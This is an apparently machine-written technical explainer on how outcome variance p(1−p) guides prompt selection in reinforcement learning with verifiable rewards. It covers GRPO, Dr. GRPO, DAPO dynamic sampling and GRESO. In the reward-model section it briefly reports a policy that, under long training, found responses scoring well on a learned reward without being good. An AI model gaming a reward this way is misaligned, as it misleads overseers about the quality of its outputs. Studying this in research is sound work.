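# Outcome variance across sampled responses as a guide to which training examples matter

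## What is outcome variance, and how is it measured?

A language model often gives different answers to the same question because it chooses each word partly at random. Outcome variance measures how much those answers vary between right and wrong. It is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, and largest when half are right. Researchers use it to choose training data because they expect a model to learn most from tasks it can do but does not do reliably.

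Outcome variance helps trainers choose practice questions for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely. A related quantity, preference variance, helps them choose examples for preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers ranked by people or other models. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) found preference variances from near 0 to the maximum of 0.25 in two common datasets. In human labelling, disagreement among a model's answers can direct annotators to the examples where a label would help most. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations, and engineers can compute that direction by contrasting good and bad attempts at the same question.

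### One step of training

A prompt is the question or task given to the model. The model replies one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over possible replies, and the reinforcement-learning literature calls the model, viewed this way, a policy. A single reply drawn from the policy is a sampled response, which most papers call a rollout.

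A verifier is a program or model that scores a response. For a maths problem it may compare the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it may run tests (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). The score, or reward, is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tulu 3* (2024) named training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The older method used a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a response, and RLVR replaces it with a simple check. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that a reward of 1 certifies only the final answer, not every step of the reasoning.

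In one RLVR step on one maths problem, the trainer gives the prompt to the policy and samples a group of responses, often eight. The verifier marks each response 1 or 0. The learning algorithm converts the marks into weights, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters so that the responses with better marks become slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. A real step does this for many prompts at once, and the next step samples from the changed model.

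A group is unanimous if all its responses receive the same score, and mixed otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each response's score only with the other scores in its group, so a unanimous group gives it no difference in scores to learn from.

### The definition

Write p for the success rate: the probability that the verifier marks the current policy's response to a given prompt as correct. The score is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its average is p. Variance is the average squared distance from the average. A correct response lies 1 − p above the average and an incorrect one lies p below it, so the variance is

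p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The outcome variance of a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. The curve is fairly flat near its peak: a success rate of 0.4 still gives 0.24, and 0.3 gives 0.21, but 0.1 gives only 0.09. High variance means that a prompt is of middling difficulty for the model, but low variance can mean that it is either easy or hard, because the curve is symmetric and a prompt the model solves one time in ten has the same variance as one it solves nine times in ten.

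Terminology varies between papers. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call the outcome variance, p(1 − p), "learnability", following earlier work on teaching agents through graded tasks. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the same word for the probability that a group comes out mixed, which is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ for a group of size G. Bay and Yearick use the standard deviation. All three measures peak at p = 0.5 but fall at different rates towards the extremes. With groups of eight, a prompt at p = 0.05 has 19% of the outcome variance of a prompt at p = 0.5, but 34% of its chance of a mixed group and 44% of its standard deviation. *HTPO* (2026) uses "difficulty" for a different quantity, the failure rate, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the success rate falls.

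The formula p(1 − p) holds only for right-or-wrong scores. Some tasks, such as following a detailed writing instruction, have no right-or-wrong answer, so a judge model awards points against a list of criteria. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to these continuous scores by using their variance directly. An average of 0.5 no longer implies high variance, since the variance is zero if every response earns exactly half the points. For scores between 0 and 1 with average m, the variance is at most m(1 − m), and it reaches that maximum only if every score is 0 or 1.

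### Estimating it from a handful of responses

Trainers don't know the success rate p in advance, so they sample K responses to the prompt, count the c correct ones, and estimate p as c/K. The obvious estimate of outcome variance is then (c/K)(1 − c/K).

On average this comes out slightly too low. The estimated success rate itself moves from one set of K responses to the next, with variance p(1 − p)/K, and a calculation that measures spread around the set's own average misses that part. Its expected value is therefore p(1 − p) − p(1 − p)/K, or (K − 1)/K times the true figure. Multiplying by K/(K − 1), a step that statisticians call Bessel's correction, removes the bias. Foster and colleagues give both versions. For eight responses the factor is 8/7:

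| Correct responses out of 8 | Estimated success rate | Estimate without correction | Estimate with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected value for an even split exceeds 0.25, the maximum true outcome variance. This is harmless because the correction makes the estimate right on average over many groups, not necessarily in each one. The correction does not change the ranking of prompts if each prompt gets the same number of responses. It can change the ranking when the numbers differ, because it multiplies the variance by 4/3 for four responses but only 32/31 for thirty-two.

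Eight responses give only a coarse estimate of variance, since the uncorrected estimate can take just five values (0, 0.109, 0.188, 0.234 and 0.25). *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) warns that the same prompt can cross a difficulty threshold when resampled, even if the model has not changed. A zero in the last row of the table could occur even with a true success rate somewhat below 1.

The correction also assumes that the K responses are drawn independently, as they are in most software. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sampler that spreads the responses out so that they repeat one another less, while each response taken alone still follows the policy's distribution exactly. With such a sampler, c/K is still correct on average, but its variance is generally no longer p(1 − p)/K, so the factor K/(K − 1) is no longer justified.

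### Score variance, answer disagreement and token uncertainty

Outcome variance is easily confused with disagreement among final answers and with token-level uncertainty. Outcome variance is the spread in scores, so measuring it requires a verifier or a reward model. Measuring disagreement among final answers requires no labels, only a way to tell when two answers are the same. Token-level uncertainty can be computed from a single response, using the probabilities the model assigns to each next token.

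The usual measure for answers and tokens is entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as more options share it evenly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per question and computed entropy for both answers and tokens. Their answer-level entropy is −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ, where qⱼ is the share of responses that end in answer j, wrong answers included. Their token-level entropy applies the same formula to the next-token probabilities at each position and averages over the response. For free-form text, where the same answer can be worded differently, semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes.

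Suppose the prompt asks how many prime numbers there are below 100. The correct answer is 25. A policy that replies 21, 22, 23, 24, 26, 27, 28 and 30 in eight attempts disagrees with itself as much as eight attempts allow, yet the verifier gives every response a zero. Other patterns separate the two quantities in other ways (entropies use natural logarithms):

| Eight sampled responses | Outcome variance (uncorrected) | Answer entropy |
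|---|---|---|
| Eight different wrong answers | 0 | 2.08 |
| The same wrong answer eight times | 0 | 0 |
| Four correct, four with the same wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Four correct, four different wrong answers | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The prompt with eight different wrong answers would rank at the top of this list by disagreement but at the bottom by outcome variance. However, zero disagreement does imply zero outcome variance if the verifier scores only the final answer, because identical answers then receive identical scores.

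Yu and colleagues give an exact account of how these fit together. For a verifier that always returns the same score for the same response, the entropy H of the complete response splits into three parts:

H(response) = H(score) + p · H(response, given correct) + (1 − p) · H(response, given incorrect).

H(score) is the uncertainty about success or failure. Like outcome variance, it depends only on p, peaks at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The other terms measure the variety among correct responses and among incorrect ones. The same identity holds for final answers instead of whole responses. For the eight different wrong answers, all 2.08 units of entropy come from the last term. In the bottom row of the table, 0.69 comes from the score and another 0.69 from the variety of wrong answers.

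Agreement among responses also doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Some methods train without reference answers by treating the most frequent answer as the right one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares this majority reward with the true score. If five of eight responses share a wrong answer and three are correct, the majority reward gives the five a 1 and the three a 0, the reverse of their true scores, but the variance is 0.234 under both rewards. *TRUER* (2026) compared how often 32 responses contain a correct answer with how often a vote among them selects it, and concluded that answer frequency does not reliably identify the correct answer.

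Token-level uncertainty is an even less direct measure of outcome variance. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR and found that in ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. A larger model, DAPO-32B, showed the same pattern, though both entropies fell in some other models. Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls because a model can spread its probability over many wordings and still arrive at the same number. Token entropy does carry some information about correctness. Yu and colleagues found that it was higher in failed responses than in successful ones for all 12 trained models they compared. However, entropy has been a poor substitute for measured success rates. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested an estimator based on the entropy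 of whole responses and found that it systematically overestimated the difficulty of easy prompts.

### A property of the prompt and the policy together

A prompt's outcome variance depends on the policy, because p is that policy's success rate on the prompt. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran two models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b, on the same 15,470 maths problems, with eight responses per problem from each model. For each model, they sorted the problems by whether it solved them never, sometimes or always. Switching models changed the class of 32.3% of the problems. With only eight responses per problem, some of these changes must be due to chance, but the choice of model plainly matters.

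Measured outcome variance also depends on the sampling conditions. When Lu and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b fixed and raised its maximum response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems with no correct response fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many of the apparent failures were responses cut off by the length limit. An estimate of outcome variance is therefore meaningful only alongside the model, length limit and sampling settings used to obtain it.

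*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that training changes the policy at every step and that the success rate drifts with it. Old measurements therefore become less accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and checked several existing methods of predicting its failure rate on each prompt against fresh measurements. The average error exceeded 0.25 for every method and began to grow after roughly 40 training steps. The corresponding figure between two independent measurements of the same model was about 0.17.

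Mixed prompts can also run short. Foster and colleagues picked the highest-variance questions at each step from a pool four times the size of the training batch. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model's accuracy on its training questions approached 95%. The pool then no longer contained enough high-variance questions, so they had to double its size.

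## Why do mixed outcomes produce a training signal?

A shortage of mixed prompts is a problem because of how reinforcement learning turns right-or-wrong scores into changes in a model's parameters. The size of each prompt's update depends on its outcome variance.

### From scores to a gradient

The goal of training is to raise the success rate p. The gradient ∇p gives the rate at which p changes with each of the model's parameters, and a small step in the direction of ∇p raises p fastest. Computing ∇p directly is infeasible for a language model because p is a sum over every possible response, but the policy gradient, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives a way to estimate ∇p from samples.

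Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and let R(y) be the verifier's score, 1 or 0. Then p = Σ π(y)R(y). Only π depends on the parameters, so ∇p = Σ R(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this becomes an average over responses drawn from the policy:

∇p = E[R(y) s(y)], where s(y) = ∇log π(y).

The vector s(y) is the direction that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Statisticians call it the score function, but it is unrelated to the verifier's score, so "log-probability gradient" is a clearer name here.

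The average of s(y) over all responses is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. Subtracting the same number b from every score therefore leaves the average unchanged:

∇p = E[(R(y) − b) s(y)].

The number b is a baseline, and R(y) − b is the advantage. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt's expected score as the standard near-optimal choice. For right-or-wrong scores, this is p.

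With b = p, a correct response has advantage 1 − p and occurs with probability p. An incorrect one has advantage −p and occurs with probability 1 − p. Write s₊ for the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses and s₋ for that of the incorrect ones. Then

∇p = p(1 − p)s₊ − (1 − p)p s₋ = p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋).

The gradient of the success rate is the outcome variance multiplied by the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses. If either factor is zero, the prompt provides no training signal.

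Outcome variance does not measure the second factor, which sets the direction of the update and part of its size. Suppose a broken verifier marks each response "correct" or "incorrect" by coin toss. The outcome variance is 0.25, the maximum, but the two sets of responses are the same on average, so s₊ = s₋ and the true gradient is zero. A particular group of eight responses would still move the model, but in a random direction.

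### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

A trainer doesn't know p, so the baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict it, often one as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which uses the group's average score instead. For response i in a group, the advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Every token in the response receives this same advantage. The full algorithm also limits how far one batch of responses can change a token's probability, but the limit has no effect on the first update after sampling.

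If all the scores in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes every advantage in the group zero.

For mixed groups, Bay and Yearick derive the update exactly. Suppose k of the G responses are correct, and let m = k/G and σ = √(m(1 − m)), the group's standard deviation. The correct responses make up a share m of the group and have advantage (1 − m)/σ. The incorrect ones make up a share 1 − m and have advantage −m/σ. The average of advantage times log-probability gradient is therefore

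(m(1 − m)/σ)(s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋),

where the bars mark averages within the group. The standard deviation appears in the denominator of the advantage, yet the update as a whole is proportional to it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division. Their version, Dr. GRPO, uses Âᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R), and the update becomes σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). In a large group σ² approaches p(1 − p), so Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate itself, while GRPO replaces the factor p(1 − p) with its square root. (Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty on each token smaller in a long incorrect response than in a short one.)

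| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO advantage if correct | GRPO advantage if incorrect | Factor in GRPO update (σ) | Factor in Dr. GRPO update (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". The extra weight is relative to Dr. GRPO. Under both algorithms, the factor is largest for prompts solved half the time (p = 0.5), but it falls more slowly under GRPO as p moves away from 0.5. In large groups, the factor at p = 0.1 is 60% of its value at p = 0.5 under GRPO, and 36% under Dr. GRPO.

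The division also changes what training maximises. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and multiplying ∇p by this derivative gives √(p(1 − p))(s₊ − s₋), the GRPO update. With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. Both are highest when the model solves every prompt, but the same gain in p raises 2 arcsin √p more when p is near 0 or 1.

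Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. They assumed that correct and incorrect responses differ by the same amount on every problem. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because the eight responses to such a problem are often all correct or all incorrect.

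Foster and colleagues appear to contradict this by concluding that GRPO's normalisation makes the gradient's size independent of outcome variance. They calculate the average squared size of each response's own contribution, which the division does make independent of p. However, the contributions partly cancel when the algorithm averages them, leaving a factor of σ.

### How often a group is unanimous

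The chance that G independent responses are all correct or all incorrect is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick calculated that, on Big-Math, all responses would have the same outcome in 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. Many training runs use dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and samples replacements.

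The true gradient can be nonzero even when a group is unanimous. At a success rate of p = 0.01, 8% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. Under Dr. GRPO, only these mixed groups contribute to the update, but averaged over many groups of size G, it is exactly (G − 1)/G times ∇p, and the learning rate can absorb that constant. GRPO does lose some signal when groups are small. In Bay and Yearick's calculation for a model with a single parameter, groups of eight at p = 0.05 deliver on average only 54% of the update that very large groups would. Reaching 95% takes groups of 69, compared with 11 at p = 0.5.

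Sampling more responses per prompt makes it less likely that they all get the same outcome by chance, but it doesn't increase the outcome variance, p(1 − p). As p approaches 0 or 1, the true gradient shrinks, even with unlimited samples.

It is hard to tell from sampled responses whether a problem's outcomes never vary or only rarely do. In Big-Math, 4.0% of problems had no correct response in 64 attempts and 7.2% had no incorrect one. Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as unanimous at every group size, but 64 attempts are too few to support that. A problem with a true success rate of 1% would go unsolved in all 64 about half the time.

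### The KL penalty still acts

Some versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* adds this penalty to the loss, not the advantage. When all responses in a group receive the same score, their advantages are zero, but the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward instead. A group-based algorithm that did the same could give responses with identical verifier scores different total rewards.

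In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance while training models on multi-turn tasks. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and separated the task gradient from the regularisation gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. The task gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the regularisation gradient was about the same size in all six groups. Low-variance prompts therefore changed the model mainly through regularisation. Wang and colleagues argue that this pushes a model towards stock reasoning that hardly depends on the question.

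Many RLVR runs omit the penalty, so the issue doesn't arise in them. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty was useful with learned reward models, which are accurate only for responses like those they were trained on. A rule-based verifier doesn't have this limit, and dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses.

### Vanishing gradients

A small p(1 − p) would matter less if the other factor, s₊ − s₋, could grow enough to compensate. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit that rules this out for any given network. For rewards between −1 and 1, let V be the expected reward on a prompt and STD the standard deviation of the reward across responses. Then

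‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ · STD^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ is the largest amount by which a small change in the parameters can move the network's outputs. If STD falls by a factor of eight, the limit falls by a factor of four. The expected reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient vanishes whether the model always gets a prompt wrong or always gets it right. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient of the whole batch, doesn't help, because the prompt's share of that gradient is still negligible.

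Razin, Zhou and colleagues then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. One of these was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. On it, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much its average reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05 under supervised finetuning, which trains directly on reference answers. Reinforcement learning did worst relative to supervised finetuning on the datasets with more low-spread prompts.

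This comparison alone can't show that vanishing gradients were the cause, because reinforcement learning might have failed to find good responses among so many possible ones. Further experiments therefore used small classification tasks with a handful of possible answers, where the exact gradient could be computed without sampling. Each model was first trained to spread its probability over several labels, and then a label outside that set was rewarded for some of the examples. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised finetuning reached it quickly.

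In a simple model with one parameter θ and success rate p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, which is p(1 − p), while supervised finetuning follows the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p. At p = 0.001, the first gradient is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.999. So a reference answer provides a strong signal even if the model would almost never produce it.

This also suggests that a preliminary round of supervised finetuning could help. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate or adding randomness didn't improve on that. Supervised finetuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. A round with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full round.

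### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

A learned reward model gives graded scores, so outcome variance depends partly on how far apart it places good and bad responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the consequences. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

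where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy's responses. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows by a factor of ten. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It adds to the 2023 result by showing that the gradient can't quickly recover once training starts.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure the distance between scores. A reward model that gives three likely responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 may rank them perfectly and still produce almost no gradient. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost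 every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. The second model in their proof works quickly because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong existing reward model standing in for human preferences. They put all the reward models on a common scale, since multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance but nothing of substance. Five learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. A sixth matched the true ranking exactly but had a variance of only 0.11, and the true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the gain,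 at 0.94. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from very few reward models.

High variance was not enough either. Among four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every starting model, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best true reward. In the Pythia experiment, long training on a learned reward model could eventually lower the true reward because the policy found responses that scored well without being good.

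### Why the bounds don't rank prompts

All of these theorems set a maximum on the gradient or a minimum on the training time. They prove that a prompt with very little variance can't contribute much, but a prompt with high variance may also contribute little, as the coin-tossing verifier shows.

The same gap appears in the theory behind LILO, Foster and colleagues' method for selecting high-variance questions. A small step along the gradient with learning rate β raises the success rate p by about β‖∇p‖². Foster and colleagues show that, without GRPO's normalisation, ‖∇p‖² is at most p(1 − p) times the average squared length of the log-probability gradient. The maximum gain is therefore proportional to outcome variance, but the actual gain may be far smaller, and the multiplier differs between prompts.

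The two-factor formula gives the gain itself, to the same approximation:

β [p(1 − p)]² ‖s₊ − s₋‖².

A prompt with p = 0.5 has higher outcome variance than one with p = 0.2 (0.25 against 0.16), but the second still gives the larger gain if its difference s₊ − s₋ is more than about 1.6 times as long. Picking the high-variance prompt is a reasonable bet if nothing is known about the lengths of these differences.

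That gain is only on the prompt used for training, but training is meant to improve performance on other questions. A small step along the gradient for prompt A changes the success rate on prompt B by about β ∇p_A · ∇p_B. This product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, near zero if they are unrelated, and negative if learning A makes the model worse at B. The outcome variance of A affects the size of the change but doesn't determine its sign, so experiments are needed to find out whether high-variance prompts transfer better than others.

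### More prompts or more responses?

GRPO needs several responses per prompt because it uses the group's mean score as its baseline. With a group of one, the only score equals the mean, so the advantage is always zero. Policy gradients in general don't require a group. If a trainer already has a good estimate b of the success rate, it can compute a usable advantage, R − b, from a single response with reward R.

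Choi and colleagues asked how best to spend a fixed number of responses in that case. They looked at gradient variance, which is easy to confuse with outcome variance. It measures how much the estimated update would change if the trainer drew a different batch, so lower is better. For B responses in total, with m responses for each of B/m randomly drawn prompts, they proved that

gradient variance = (1/B) Σ_w + (m/B) Σ_b.

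The first term, Σ_w, comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, and its contribution is the same however the trainer divides the budget. The second, Σ_b, comes from differences between prompts, and its contribution grows with m. Sampling eight responses to one prompt averages out the randomness of individual responses, but not the effect of the prompt they share. With a fixed baseline, gradient variance is therefore lowest when the trainer samples one response per prompt.

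An experiment on OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model, tested this using success rates measured in advance as baselines. At each of 20 training steps, sampling eight responses for each of fewer prompts gave a higher gradient variance than sampling one response for each of many prompts. The gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects than when they were all maths. The variances are approximated from the optimiser's running averages, because computing them exactly is impractical for a model of this size.

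The result depends on having the baseline, which usually requires extra responses or a second network. Choi and colleagues' method, POISE, predicts it from the model's internal activations and uses two responses per prompt. With the same compute budget, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on six subjects averaged 58.1% across a set of benchmarks with POISE and 56.8% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used eight responses per prompt. A simpler method, which also sampled two responses and used each one's score as the baseline for the other, reached 56.4%. Its baseline could only be 0 or 1, which is less precise than an average over eight responses, but it scored nearly as well as DAPO. This suggests that training on more prompts made up for much of the lost precision.

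Selecting prompts by outcome variance involves the same trade-off, because a fresh estimate of a prompt's variance takes several responses, each of which could have been sampled for a new prompt instead.

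## How do training runs avoid unanimous groups, and what do they save?

Generating responses usually takes longer than any other part of an RLVR run, and a unanimous group takes as long to generate as a mixed one. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured this wasted generation on DeepScaleR, a pool of 37,970 maths problems. Before training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems. The share of unanimous groups can grow during training. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO and found that about 80% of groups were unanimous late in the run.

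### Masking, replacing and skipping

Papers use "dropping" or "filtering" for three operations with different costs.

Masking excludes a unanimous group from the update after the model has generated its responses. The group's advantages are already zero, so leaving it out removes nothing from the task gradient. Masking avoids computing gradients for those responses and removes any KL penalty on them. It can also change the size of the update. If 64 of 128 groups are mixed, dividing their summed gradients by 64 instead of 128 doubles the update.

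Replacing unanimous groups, known as dynamic sampling, means generating groups for more prompts until the batch has its full number of mixed groups. If a share q of groups are mixed, the trainer generates 1/q groups on average for each one it keeps, or five if q is 20%.

Skipping means rejecting a prompt before the model generates any response to it. The trainer usually draws more candidate prompts than it needs and chooses among them using only information it already has, as *LEEPS* (2026) describes. This can take very little compute, but mistakes are hard to detect because there are no responses to show how the model would have done on a skipped prompt.

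For a batch of B groups:

| Operation | Groups generated per update | Mixed groups in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | B | about qB |
| Replacing | about B/q | B |
| Skipping | B | more than qB if the predictions are good |

### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced dynamic sampling as part of a modified GRPO. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate G responses to each.
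2. Score the responses.
3. Discard every group with no correct responses or no incorrect ones, and put the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, return to the first step without changing the model.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, was trained on about 17,000 maths problems, with batches of 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. It was then tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, which it attempted 32 times. Plain GRPO reached 30% accuracy. Four other changes, added one after another, brought this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.

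That is the largest single gain in the sequence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic sampling. Yu, Zhang and colleagues added dynamic sampling last, so the eight points include any interaction with the earlier changes. Eight points on 30 problems is also a difference of between two and three problems, and the comparison gives one figure per configuration.

Dynamic sampling needs more responses per step, but *DAPO* reports that the run reached the same accuracy in fewer steps and slightly less time. Hardware often has idle capacity while a few very long responses finish, and the extra responses can use it. The added time per step depends on the system. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed a step at 122 seconds with GRPO and 212 seconds with DAPO, and generation accounted for almost all of the difference.

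A small ablation in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no accuracy gain from dynamic sampling. However, the rule the paper describes can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the worse ones. DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups, so the result may not apply to it.

### Predicting from a prompt's own history

The simplest way to avoid generating groups that will be discarded is to remove the prompts likely to produce them. Koyluoglu describes two examples. POLARIS, a training recipe for reasoning models, starts by removing prompts that the model solves in all eight of eight attempts, and after each training stage removes those it solves more than 90% of the time. MobileRL, which trains agents to operate phones, lowers a task's sampling weight after two epochs (passes through the data) with no success, and removes the task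 after three more. Pruning takes little compute, but a prompt removed for being too hard can't return when the model improves.

Zheng and colleagues' method, GRESO, makes skipping a matter of chance. It skips a prompt with probability

1 − aᶻ,

where z is the number of unanimous groups the prompt has produced in a row, up to its latest appearance, and a is an exploration probability. With a = 0.5, the chance of skipping is 50% after one unanimous group, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. A single mixed group resets z to zero.

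The algorithm adjusts *a* during training to keep the share of generated groups that are unanimous near a target, which Zheng and colleagues set at 25%. After each step, *a* falls by one percentage point if the unanimous share is above its target and rises by one if it is below. Prompts that the model always fails and prompts that it always solves have separate values of *a*. The always-failed prompts get two-thirds of the target, on the intuition that they are more worth retrying as the model improves.

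Some unanimous groups still get through. GRESO discards and replaces them, as dynamic sampling does, but generates smaller top-up batches. For example, if the batch is still 32 mixed groups short and 60% of recent groups were unanimous, it generates 1.25 × 32/0.4 = 100 more groups, where 1.25 is a safety margin.

The method relies on prompts giving similar results from one epoch to the next. In a GRPO run, over 90% of the prompts with a unanimous group in a given epoch had also produced one in an earlier epoch, and about 80% of those with an earlier unanimous group produced another. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because about 80% of all groups were unanimous by the end of that run. Training a smaller model with GRESO provides better evidence. Over 70% of the groups GRESO generated were mixed, at a stage when only around 20% were mixed with dynamic sampling.

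Zheng and colleagues compared GRESO with dynamic sampling on the DAPO problems combined with MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Method | Responses (millions) | Hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 7.6 | 52.6 | 48.4% |
| | GRESO | 3.3 | 37.9 | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 2.4 | 101.9 | 61.0% |
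| | GRESO | 1.6 | 72.7 | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dynamic sampling | 13.1 | 178.0 | 57.8% |
| | GRESO | 6.3 | 88.3 | 57.5% |

The hours cover 1,000 training steps, but the responses are counted only up to the checkpoint with the best accuracy. On the first model, GRESO used 57% fewer responses and 28% fewer hours. Zheng and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which makes both methods look better. The version published at the NeurIPS conference adds models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and reports the same maximum speedups, 2.4 times for generation and 2.0 times for training as a whole.

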